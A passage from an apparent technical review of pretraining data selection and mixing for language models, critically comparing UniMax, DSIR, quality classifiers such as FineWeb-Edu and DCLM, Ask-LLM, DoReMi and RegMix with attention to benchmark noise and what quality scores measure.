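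Parmar and colleagues report one score per mixture and don't report how scores vary across random seeds. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.24 points across three seeds for an average over ten benchmarks. Using that as a rough substitute, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.34 points. The 1.07-point gain from fine-grained quality buckets is then about three standard deviations, the 0.64-point gain from grouped topics is about two, and the 0.38-point gain from grouped quality buckets is about one. This probably understates the noise, because Parmar and colleagues average over six benchmarks, and such an average is usually noisier than one over ten. The losses from toxicity are too large to be easily explained by chance.

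There are two further reasons for caution. If eight runs of an identical recipe had a standard deviation of 0.24, the best would beat their average by about a third of a point through luck. All eight mixtures are also compared with a single baseline run, so an unlucky baseline would make every mixture look better. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, all eight mixtures scored lower than the baseline. Evening out the buckets may harm that ability, or the baseline may have had a lucky score on that test.

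When near-identical pages appear in several sources, deduplication keeps one copy and deletes the others. In another experiment, Parmar and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens and changed only which sources had priority. The average score on the same six benchmarks was 58.93 when they kept copies from newer sources, 59.96 when they chose at random, and 60.47 when they kept copies from older sources. This 1.5-point range is larger than any gain from attribute buckets. Either this data-cleaning choice matters more than the attribute labels did, or the difference is mostly noise, in which case a one-point gain from a single run isn't convincing.

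The baseline also used a different weighting rule. It sampled each snapshot in proportion to its token count, while the attribute runs used UniMax, so those runs changed both the buckets and the rule. The change of rule probably didn't inflate the gains, because when Parmar and colleagues tried UniMax on the five snapshots without attributes, it did worse than weighting by token count. They suggest that the snapshots differ in usefulness, so equal shares are a poor choice. The fine-grained quality mixture beat the baseline even though fine-grained buckets tend to even out the snapshots' shares, which had lowered the score in the test without attributes.

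A better control would assign pages to buckets at random, keep the bucket sizes the same and apply UniMax. This would repeat some pages and skip others without changing the kinds of text in the mixture. If random buckets gave no gain, the attribute would be the likely cause of the improvement.

### Are equal shares a good choice?

UniMax has done well in comparisons where the buckets are sources. Parmar and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from their English sources. UniMax with a one-epoch cap averaged 67.14, compared with 65.85 for weights set by hand according to perceived quality. DoReMi, which learns the weights with a small trial model, gave most of the weight to web crawls and scored 65.63. With caps of two and four epochs, UniMax averaged 66.50 and 66.61. The team had far more text than it could use, and they suggest that repeated pages were less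 useful than new ones.

The advantage didn't extend to source code. A rule that gives more weight to the most common programming languages scored 20.73% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and UniMax scored 20.12%. The difference is one problem, but UniMax also scored slightly lower on a second coding benchmark.

In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) compared nine existing mixtures on one public corpus, using models of 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters. They tested the mixtures both with plentiful data and with sources shrunk so that the models had to repeat text. UniMax was the best of the nine in both settings. Sampling equally from every source did fairly well when data was plentiful but badly when it was scarce, and sampling in proportion to source size did the reverse.

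Held and colleagues also explain that UniMax assumes every bucket is equally useful. Under that assumption, the best policy is to minimise the sum of the squared shares, subject to the epoch cap, as UniMax does. The assumption is a natural starting point for languages and perhaps tolerable for topics, but it's strange for quality buckets, since the labels are meant to identify which documents are more useful.

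UtiliMax, the study's own method, also favours equal shares but adds an estimate of how useful each source is. In one version, a language model reads 256 documents per source and rates how useful they would be for each benchmark. At the largest scale, this version had the best average rank of the 15 methods in the study, 3.4 with plentiful data and 2.9 with scarce data, where 1 would mean first place on every task. UniMax was second or close to it, at 3.8 and 3.7. When the team used the same ratings without favouring equal shares, the ranks worsened to 11.2 and 4.4. Usefulness estimates seem to help a little, as long as the mix of sources stays varied.

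In an NVIDIA follow-up, *Maximize Your Data's Potential*, Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) stopped giving quality buckets equal shares. They used a newer classifier to sort text from 99 Common Crawl snapshots into five buckets. The top bucket held 36% of the tokens and the bottom one 5.8%. Without its epoch cap, UniMax would give each bucket 20%, more than tripling the share of the worst text and nearly halving the share of the best. Feng and colleagues instead set the weights by hand and trained 8-billion-parameter models on four of the resulting mixtures.

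| Top tier | Second tier | Middle and fourth tiers | Bottom tier | Overall average | MMLU | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 25% | 18% (none from the fourth) | 0% | 46.01 | 57.09 | 61.16 |
| 57% | 25% | 15% | 3% | 45.11 | 56.69 | 61.77 |
| 51.5% | 23.5% | 23% | 2% | 44.17 | 56.29 | 60.74 |
| 45% | 20% | 32% | 3% | 44.06 | 55.73 | 60.57 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should repeat or favour the best crawl text and drop the bottom two tiers. Their results support the first recommendation better than the second. Both mixtures with 57% from the top tier beat the other two on MMLU and on the reasoning tasks. But adding 5% from the bottom two tiers lowered MMLU by only 0.4 points and raised the reasoning score by 0.6, so the main evidence for excluding those tiers is the overall average.

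Feng and colleagues' results suggest that UniMax isn't the best way to use quality labels, and that better weights might raise scores by more than the one point Parmar and colleagues gained from quality buckets. However, neither NVIDIA study compares UniMax with hand-set quality weights on the same buckets.

### Attributes as a target for selection

Parmar and colleagues also used the labels as a target for DSIR, a resampling method from *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023). DSIR works in three steps.

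The first step is to count words and pairs of neighbouring words in the pool and in the target reference set. "Alice is eating" contains five items: "Alice", "is", "eating", "Alice is" and "is eating". A hash function, which turns any string into a number, assigns each item to one of 10,000 slots. This keeps the table small, although unrelated items sometimes share a slot. The share of all items that fall into slot j is t_j in the target and r_j in the pool.

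The second step is to give each document x a weight. If z_j is the number of its items in slot j, then

log w(x) = Σ_j z_j × log(t_j / r_j)

The weight w(x) estimates how much more probable a document is in the target than in the pool, treating the document as a bag of independent words and word pairs. Each occurrence of a word twice as common in the target as in the pool adds log 2, or about 0.69, to log w(x), and each occurrence of a word half as common subtracts the same amount.

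In the third step, DSIR samples documents without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. It does this by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each document's log-weight and keeping the documents with the highest totals. The randomness is useful because it lets in some documents that are less typical of the target. When Xie and colleagues instead kept the highest-weighted documents, the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell from 82.3 to 81.4.

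Document length can distort the weights. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that the log-ratios are negative on average over text from the pool, so a typical document's score falls as it gets longer. If the average is −0.01 per item, a page with 1,000 items scores −10 and one with 2,000 scores −20. The longer page's weight is then about 22,000 times smaller, even though its text resembles the target just as closely. Xie and colleagues avoided this because they had cut The Pile into pieces of 128 words. On whole web pages, the published formula selects pages partly for being short. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* also tests averaging the log-ratios instead of adding them, which reduces the bias.

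With Wikipedia and books as the target, Xie and colleagues' method, DSIR, averaged 82.30 on GLUE, compared with 80.25 for random selection and 79.85 for GPT-3-style filtering. Each score is an average over five runs of fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on each task. About three quarters of DSIR's gain over random selection came from two of the eight tasks, and the scores on both varied by more than a point between runs.

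NVIDIA's gains from DSIR were smaller. In a first set of experiments, Parmar and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 165 billion tokens from two snapshots. Selecting across the whole corpus gained 0.14 points, while applying DSIR to each source separately raised the average from 54.30 to 54.71. The effect may have been small partly because they kept 95% of the documents, whereas Xie and colleagues had kept about 3% of The Pile. Dropping the other 5% makes each remaining document only about 5% more common. But stricter selection didn't help. The average was 54.25 when they kept 87.5% of the documents and 54.55 when they kept 80%, which looks more like noise than a trend.

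The choice of target had a larger effect. Adding scientific papers from arXiv and grant abstracts from the US National Institutes of Health to the Wikipedia and books target lowered the average from 54.71 to 54.02, and using the scientific texts alone lowered it to 53.71. With the mixed target, LAMBADA fell from 51.5 to 46.9, while the average of the other five benchmarks barely changed. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, so a target with a smaller proportion of books probably brought in less text that helps with that test. Xie and colleagues found that the target also mattered when they continued training an existing model on text selected for one task and tested it on another. With the worst match for each task, scores fell by an average of 6%.

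The next table compares the usual target with the one that Parmar and colleagues built from their labels.

| Training text | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected crawl text | 54.90 | |
| DSIR, Wikipedia and books as target | 55.35 | +0.45 |
| DSIR, low-toxicity, high-quality documents as target | 55.63 | +0.73 |

The attribute labels account for only the last 0.28 points, since DSIR with the usual target already gained 0.45. By the same rough estimate of seed noise as before, 0.28 is less than one standard deviation, so the experiment doesn't establish that the attribute target is better. It does suggest that the attribute target is no worse, which could be useful because a developer can build one from the crawl for any language or subject that has a classifier, without a large collection of books.

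Parmar and colleagues also note that selecting partly for low toxicity didn't reduce accuracy. This fits the explanation that the toxicity buckets did badly because UniMax added toxic text. But the evidence is limited because the target combined two attributes, so a benefit from gaining well-written pages could hide any harm from losing toxic ones.

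## How much does selecting by a quality score help, and what does the score measure?

Parmar and colleagues' quality buckets raised the average benchmark score by about a point, using a rule that didn't take into account which bucket was better. Filtering uses the quality score more fully and has often produced larger gains, up to 11 points on one benchmark. But the gains depend heavily on which examples of good text the classifier was trained on and on what the benchmarks test.

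### Removing the worst pages

C4 is a cleaned Common Crawl snapshot from 2019. Longpre and colleagues scored its pages with the classifier Google used for its language models PaLM and GLaM. They trained a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model on the pages kept by each of four increasingly strict filters, and by an inverse filter that removed the highest-scoring 27% of pages. They then fine-tuned the models and tested them on seven groups of question-answering datasets. One group, the contrast sets, consists of questions edited slightly to change the right answer. The table gives the percentage change from a model trained on all of C4.

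| Pages kept | Average | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Biomedical | Academic | Common sense | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 91% | +2.5 | +1.2 | +0.7 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +4.7 | +6.1 |
| Best 84% | +1.0 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −4.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +3.2 | +4.9 |
| Best 73% | +1.2 | −0.3 | +0.8 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +6.8 |
| Best 46% | +0.7 | −1.2 | +0.8 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +4.2 |
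| Worst 73% | −3.1 | −5.0 | −4.5 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | +1.2 | −6.4 |

The averages don't equal the means of the seven columns, presumably because some groups contain more datasets than others.

All four filters improved the average, and the mildest improved it most. The evidence that filtering helps is stronger than the evidence that mild filtering is best, because Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per setting. The gain on academic questions fell from 6.4% to nothing when the filter removed another 7% of the pages, then recovered slightly under a stricter filter. Swings of that size suggest a lot of noise in the individual columns.

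The cleanest comparison is between the two models trained on 73% of the pages, because they had the same amount of text. The model trained on the best pages gained 1.2%, while the one trained on the worst pages lost 3.1%.

Oddly, every filter hurt performance on questions about books, even though the classifier's reference set included books, and the inverse filter improved it. Academic and biomedical text tends to get low scores from this classifier, but performance on questions in those subjects gained the most from the mildest filter. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score can't predict which tasks will benefit, and they recommend measuring several kinds of quality.

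### FineWeb-Edu

Later filters were much stricter. FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, Hugging Face's cleaned web corpus, or about 9%. To compare the two, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Educational filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model also learned faster, reaching 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best public corpus on that test, needed 300 billion to get about as far. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours.

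The average over all eight benchmarks rose by only about 2%. If that means percentage points, the eight gains add up to roughly 16 points, and MMLU and ARC account for 15 of them, so the other six benchmarks improved little on average. This makes sense, since the rater gives higher scores to pages that would help teach schoolchildren, and MMLU and ARC consist of exam-style questions. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise between these knowledge tests and benchmarks such as HellaSwag.

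Validation loss shows the same specialisation. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and source code, while the FineWeb model was better on general web pages, Reddit and Twitter. The filter also left the corpus with more text about education and history and less about business, entertainment and travel. Its benefit may come partly from this change in topics, which the next section examines.

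### DataComp-LM

Comparisons between published corpora are hard to interpret because the corpora differ in much more than their filters. *DataComp-LM* avoids this problem by comparing filters on a shared pool of web text with a fixed training recipe. Its main measure, CORE, averages scores on 22 benchmarks, each rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

In a test with 1.4-billion-parameter models, those trained on text cleaned only by hand-written rules scored 27.5. Selecting pages with the fastText classifier trained on instructions and Reddit explanations raised the score to 30.2, the best result of the seven selection methods. Keeping the pages that a small language model found easiest to predict gave 29.0, and asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6. Some methods scored lower than the hand-written rules alone. Selecting pages by PageRank,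 a measure of how likely other pages are to link to them, gave 26.1.

A second set of experiments trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens. These experiments used the same fastText method but varied the examples of good text or the share of pages kept.

| Examples of good text | Pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
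| OpenHermes 2.5 and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The choice of reference set changed the CORE score by more than six points. RefinedWeb, a public corpus cleaned with hand-written rules and no quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale. The comparison is rough because these filters selected from a reproduction of RefinedWeb, not the original. Still, filtering for resemblance to Wikipedia or OpenWebText2 may have made the text worse. Most of the MMLU scores are too close to the 25% guessing rate to be useful.

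Good filtering also made hand-picked sources less valuable. Replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar material raised CORE by 2.2 points when the rest came from C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the rest came from the new filtered corpus.

*DataComp-LM* also checked whether the gains came from test questions that had leaked into the training text. When the researchers deleted passages that matched MMLU questions and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, its MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. Doing the same for HellaSwag also raised that score slightly. Leaked questions therefore probably don't explain the gains.

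### Which filter is better?

*DataComp-LM* found that its corpus, DCLM, beat FineWeb-Edu. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 280 billion tokens on DCLM scored 48.9 on CORE and 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.9 and 37.3% for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. But *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a family of small models from Hugging Face, found FineWeb-Edu ahead on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and DCLM ahead on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. The MMLU results may differ because the studies used different models, training lengths or ways of posing the questions. SmolLM2's developers chose a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, which nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on the educational tests.

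Neither comparison isolates the classifiers, because the two corpora started from different pools. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) came closer. It rebuilt both classifiers on the same embedding models, which turn a page into a list of numbers representing its content, and used the classifiers to select text in English and 20 other languages. The two performed about equally well. Much of the earlier gap may therefore have come from the pools or from fastText's simplicity, though a multilingual test isn't conclusive for English.

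Both corpora date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Together they hold 5.1 trillion tokens, while Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Developers have kept the basic methods but replaced some components. A Japanese team followed FineWeb-Edu's procedure with a different language model as the annotator and rescored all 24.5 billion documents in FineWeb (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). *From Data to Device* (2026) adapted the same approach to German and confirmed that text with higher educational scores improved a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Some newer projects change how the language model judges pages. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) has it compare pages in pairs, and uses FineWeb-Edu as one of its baselines.

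### Quality ratings compared with coverage

A developer could also ignore quality and choose pages that cover as many subjects as possible. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Its quality method, Ask-LLM, shows a language model each page and asks whether the page contains informative signal for pretraining. The page's score is the probability that the model answers "yes". Its coverage method, Density, measures how many similar pages the corpus contains for each page and samples less heavily from large groups of similar pages, regardless of their quality.

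Sachdeva and colleagues tested 22 selection methods on C4. The main models had 800 million parameters and trained on 524 billion tokens whatever the size of the selection, so a model given a tenth of C4 went through that tenth about 28 times. They combined the results of 111 tests into one number, the effective model size, which is their estimate of how large a model trained on all of C4 would need to be to do equally well.

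| Training text | Effective model size | MMLU | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 800 million | 40.7 | 73.0 |
| 10%, random | 713 million | 41.8 | 71.5 |
| 10%, Density | 802 million | 42.6 | 70.6 |
| 10%, quality classifier | 797 million | 40.5 | 65.4 |
| 10%, DSIR | 476 million | 39.8 | 65.0 |
| 10%, easiest to predict | 301 million | 36.8 | 60.9 |
| 10%, Ask-LLM | 1.5 billion | 44.2 | 78.2 |

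Density matched the full corpus with a tenth of the text, but a random tenth did almost as well, so coverage added little. Ask-LLM was the only method in the table that clearly beat training on the full corpus. Choosing the pages that a language model predicts most easily did worst. Sachdeva and colleagues found that this method selects repetitive phrases and questions without answers, and rejects well-written pages on unusual subjects.

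These results conflict with *DataComp-LM*, where asking a language model about each page did worse than fastText. The studies used different raters, pools and types of model, and *DataComp-LM* also found that a classifier's results depend on its reference set. Either method can probably do better than the other, depending on how well the developer sets it up.

Ask-LLM also adds compute. Scoring C4 with a mid-sized rater took 10 hours of accelerator time, compared with 24 to train the model. Sachdeva and colleagues estimate that the better text would let a developer cut training by 44% with no loss of performance. Scoring and training together would then take 23.4 hours, which saves almost nothing on one model but a lot if the developer reuses the scores. Google used a variant of Ask-LLM to reduce low-quality text in the training data for its Gemma 3 models.

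The Ask-LLM raters also ranked pages differently from one another. Sachdeva and colleagues compared different language models' rankings of 500,000 pages, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.42 between the two largest raters from the same model family, and −0.11 between the largest and third-largest. If there is a true ranking of web pages by quality, these raters can't all be close to it. Even so, raters with different rankings often led to similarly good models.

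### What a reference-set score measures

For classifiers trained on a reference set, basic probability shows what the score means. Write p_ref(x) for how probable document x is in the reference set and p_pool(x) for how probable it is in the pool. Their ratio is r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_pool(x). Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each. A perfect classifier's score would be the true probability that x came from the reference set, which by Bayes' rule is

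s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x)) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1)

The score rises with r, so both rank documents in the same order. Training on unequal numbers of reference and pool documents would multiply r by a constant and leave the ranking unchanged. A document can score highly because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare in the pool.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, use this result to show that filtering doesn't reproduce the reference set. Let k be the fraction of the pool that the filter keeps, and τ the lowest ratio that passes. Every surviving document becomes 1/k times as probable as before, so p_filtered(x) = p_pool(x) / k. Since p_pool(x) equals p_ref(x) / r(x), this becomes

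p_filtered(x) = p_ref(x) × 1 / (k × r(x)) if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The filtered corpus is a distorted version of the reference set. The filter removes reference-like documents with low ratios. Among the documents it keeps, the multiplier 1 / (k × r) is largest for those just above the threshold and smallest for those with the highest scores. Nait Saada and colleagues' formula therefore implies that the filter favors reference documents far from the pool when choosing what to keep, but gives them less weight than the other documents it keeps. In part of their discussion, they describe the filter as giving these documents more weight, which is true only of the selection.

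For example, suppose the pool contains only four kinds of text, and the filter keeps the top-scoring tenth.

| Kind of text | Reference set | Pool | Ratio r | Score | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked explanations | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.95 | 10% |
| Encyclopedia articles | 30% | 9% | 3.3 | 0.77 | 90% |
| Ordinary prose | 45% | 45% | 1 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Advertisements | 5% | 45% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0% |

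Ordinary prose is the most common kind of text in the reference set, but the filter removes all of it because it is just as common in the pool. Worked explanations score highest, yet their share of the filtered data is half their share of the reference set, while encyclopedia articles make up three times their reference share.

### Better benchmark scores, worse predictions

If filtering worked by imitating the reference set, a stricter filter should produce a model that predicts the reference set better. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with 350-million-parameter models trained on selections from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. Their reference sets included OpenOrca, which contains answers written by OpenAI's models, and KnowledgePile, a collection of scientific blogs and papers. Every selection had enough text to train without repetition, so repeated pages can't explain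 the results.

Accuracy on ARC-easy generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, where the strictest filter did worse, perhaps because it selected text that was too specialised. But the loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose as the filter tightened. When the reference set was OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted it worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

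In theory, a model with unlimited capacity that learned its training distribution perfectly would have a loss on the reference set of

H(ref) + KL(ref ‖ filtered)

H(ref), the entropy of the reference set, measures how unpredictable its text is and does not depend on the filter. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the filtered corpus represents the reference set. A rising loss therefore suggests that the filtered corpus is becoming less representative of the reference set.

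The invented pool shows how this can happen. Mismatch here is the share of the text that would have to change kind to match the reference set. It is 40% for the unfiltered pool and falls to 37% if the filter removes only the advertisements, but it rises to 60% if the filter keeps only the top tenth, because that also removes ordinary prose.

Nait Saada and colleagues checked this explanation by dividing KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by quality score. As the filter tightened, the loss on the highest-scoring group kept falling, while the loss on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply. Averaging over the ten groups produced the U-shaped curve. The high-scoring groups were also closer to ARC-easy in content. They also fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on either the top tenth of KnowledgePile or all of it, using the same number of tokens. Only the top tenth improved the model's ARC-easy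 score.

A filter therefore seems to raise benchmark scores by selecting text similar to the part of the reference set that least resembles the web, which happens to suit the benchmarks. Nait Saada and colleagues write that quality filtering is "about removing the 'bad', not imitating the 'good'", and they later retitled the paper *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They suggest treating the score as a way to align training text with the benchmarks rather than as a universal measure of quality.

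Removing bad text explains only part of the evidence. In *DataComp-LM*, tightening a filter from the top 20% of the pool to the top 10% added another 2.3 points, even though the looser filter had already removed the lowest-scoring four fifths. Longpre and colleagues' inverse filter, which removed high-scoring pages, also did clear harm. Some text near the top of the ranking seems especially useful, at least for these tests.

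### Matching the reference set

Importance sampling, the idea behind DSIR, matches the reference set more closely because it uses r(x) as a weight instead of a cutoff. Multiplying p_pool(x) by r(x) gives exactly p_ref(x). In the invented example, this would restore ordinary prose to 45% of the text. It would also bring back advertisements at 5%, because the reference set contains some.

Nait Saada and colleagues used two reference sets to compare filtering with CRISP, a method that groups similar documents into clusters and samples each cluster according to its share of the reference set.

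With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling gave a lower loss on that set, as the theory predicts, but filtering gave better ARC-easy scores. With the ARC-easy questions as the reference set, importance sampling did better on both measures. Matching the reference set closely is useful if the set consists of the task the developer cares about, but if it's only respectable text, a close match also reproduces the parts that don't help. However, using benchmark questions as the reference set may produce a corpus that suits that benchmark and little else.

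### A test with scrambled text

Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether the score behaves like a measure of quality. They reasoned that clean text should be easier to learn from, so a model trained on it might predict messy text better than a model trained on the messy text itself. They call this property data conditioning. It can occur only because real training is imperfect. Perfect training on the messy text would give the lowest possible loss on that text.

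To see what the pattern looks like when quality is known, they shuffled the tokens in some of the documents in web text, so a corpus with more shuffled documents was lower in quality by construction. Models trained on corpora with fewer shuffled documents generally did better, even when tested on corpora with more of them. The main exception was the model trained on completely intact text, perhaps because it had never seen a shuffled document. The pattern changed little as the models grew from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

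Nait Saada and colleagues then divided real web pages into bands by their OpenOrca quality score and repeated the test, and the ordering disappeared. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted both the top 5% and the bottom 30% of pages better than models trained on those respective bands. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may contain more varied text.

The comparison puts real quality scores at a disadvantage, because pages with different scores also differ in subject and format, while shuffling changes the order of the tokens but not the topic. A model trained on science explanations gets little practice at predicting shop listings, however clean the explanations are. A score that fails the test can therefore still be useful for selection, but the failure does show that high-scoring pages are a different kind of text, not simply cleaner versions of low-scoring ones.

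### Length and style

A real classifier can also learn accidental differences between the reference set and the pool. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to give short pages higher scores. To correct this, Nait Saada and colleagues changed the lengths of the OpenOrca examples, but the bias remained until they also chose web pages of similar length as the examples of ordinary text.

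FineWeb-Edu's rater imitates a language model's judgements and has no reference set, so the formula for r doesn't apply to it, but its scores still depend on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation and keep the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's rater was 1.19 for the originals and 1.49 for the rewritten pages. Scores from two NVIDIA raters built in a similar way rose by more than 0.4. At a threshold of 3, FineWeb-Edu's rater would reject about 6% of the pages in their original form but accept them after rewriting.

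The rise occurred in all 26 subject areas examined. Some of it may be justified, since a well-organised page can be easier to learn from. The rewriting probably also introduced some errors and omissions. But if the rater measured only educational content, its scores should have changed very little.

The labels may be part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students grade each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's original instructions. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. A gap that large could still determine whether a page near the threshold enters the corpus.

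## Does rebalancing topics and formats help?

Topic and format labels, unlike quality scores, don't rank documents from worse to better, so a developer can't tell from them what share of the data each category should get. There are also far too many ways to mix 24 topics to try them all. Parmar and colleagues made the shares as equal as UniMax allowed and gained about half a point, mostly on one science test. Wettig and colleagues used small trial models to search for better shares and gained three points. Their mixture also improved the text that quality filters select, although the size of the benefit depends on which benchmarks the search targets.

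### Leaving out one source at a time

Removing a source from the training data gives a crude measure of what it contributes. Longpre and colleagues did this with *The Pile*, whose 22 sources include web pages, books, academic papers and code. They removed one kind of source at a time, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest, and fine-tuned and tested it on 30 question-answering datasets. Removing the Common Crawl text lowered average performance by 4.8%, and removing books lowered it by 2.7%.

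Their best models used every source. They also found that adding books and varied web pages often helped more than collecting text on the subject of the test, so they recommend that developers concentrate on those two. But removing a source only shows whether it is worth including, not what share of the training text it should supply.

### DoReMi

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) sets the shares without using any benchmarks. The method trains two small models. The first, the reference model, trains on the default mixture and shows roughly how predictable each source is. While the second trains, an algorithm adjusts the shares at each step. It measures the excess loss λ_i on source i, which is how much worse the second model predicts that source than the reference model does. It then multiplies the source's share by exp(λ_i) and rescales all the shares to sum to one, so sources on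 which the second model lags gain weight. The large model then trains on the average of the shares over the second model's whole run.

On *The Pile*, DoReMi raised the share of Common Crawl text from 11% to 61% and cut arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture averaged 6.5 points higher across five tasks than one trained on the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one.

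However, the shares can change a lot with the setup. When Xie and colleagues used trial models of 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, the biggest increase went to a different web source, OpenWebText. Parmar and colleagues found that DoReMi often gave most of the weight to a single source and didn't produce a competitive mixture for English, multilingual text or code. For code, it put over 80% of the weight on Markdown, a language for formatting documents. Parmar and colleagues didn't train a model on that mixture because it left so little weight for the other 42 languages.

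DoReMi's objective may be partly responsible. At any point in training, putting all the weight on the source with the largest excess loss would maximise the objective. Only gradual updates and averaging keep the mixture spread out.

### RegMix, step by step

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained many tiny models on random mixtures and fitted a regression to predict a model's loss from its mixture. They assumed that mixtures rank the same way for tiny models as for large models trained for longer. To test this, they used 512 models of about 1 million parameters to predict how 64 models of 1 billion parameters would rank by loss on one web source. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97, but this loss is probably easier to predict than benchmark accuracy.

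The mixture can matter a lot when the sources are very different. Across the 64 larger models, HellaSwag scores ranged from 33.0 to 43.4 and LAMBADA scores from 18.9 to 33.5, depending on the mixture.

Wettig and colleagues adapted RegMix to the topic and format labels from WebOrganizer. Their pool was 200 billion tokens of cleaned and deduplicated web text. They ran the procedure separately for 24 topics, 24 formats and 24 automatic clusters. For topics, it had six steps:

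1. **Draw 512 random mixtures.** Each mixture is a list of 24 shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that sum to one. Wettig and colleagues centred it on a flattened version of the topics' natural shares. They also varied the spread, so some mixtures resembled the web and a few topics dominated others.
2. **Train a small model on each mixture.** Each model had 50 million parameters and saw 1 billion tokens. The 512 runs took about 360 GPU-hours in total, roughly as much as two runs of the final 1-billion-parameter model.
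3. **Measure the loss on correct answers.** Because models this small can only guess at most MMLU questions, Wettig and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct answer, in bits per byte, after seeing five example questions. To avoid contaminating the final test, they used questions from the benchmarks' training and validation sets.
4. **Fit a regression.** The regression adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to predict the loss from the 24 shares. There was one regression for MMLU and another for HellaSwag. To target both benchmarks, the team averaged the two predictions.
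5. **Search for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.** The search had 15 rounds of half a million candidates, and each round concentrated on the area around the best mixtures so far. A small penalty discouraged mixtures far from the natural shares, and no topic could exceed 6.5 times its natural share.
6. **Train the 1-billion-parameter model** on the winning mixture.

The limit of 6.5 comes from the size of the pool. The final model needed about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, so a topic at 6.5 times its natural share would use nearly all of its pages once. The results therefore show the effect of changing the mixture without repeating any pages.

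Wettig and colleagues checked the regression by holding back 50 of the 512 mixtures and predicting their order. The predicted order correlated with the true order at 0.86 to 0.94, depending on the labels and the benchmark.

### Two benchmarks, two mixtures

The best predicted mixture for MMLU looks very different from the best one for HellaSwag. The table gives some of the largest changes.

| Topic or format | Share of the pool | Tuned for MMLU | Tuned for HellaSwag | Tuned for both |
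|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 10.9% |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3% | 0.1% | 12.3% | 4.5% |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
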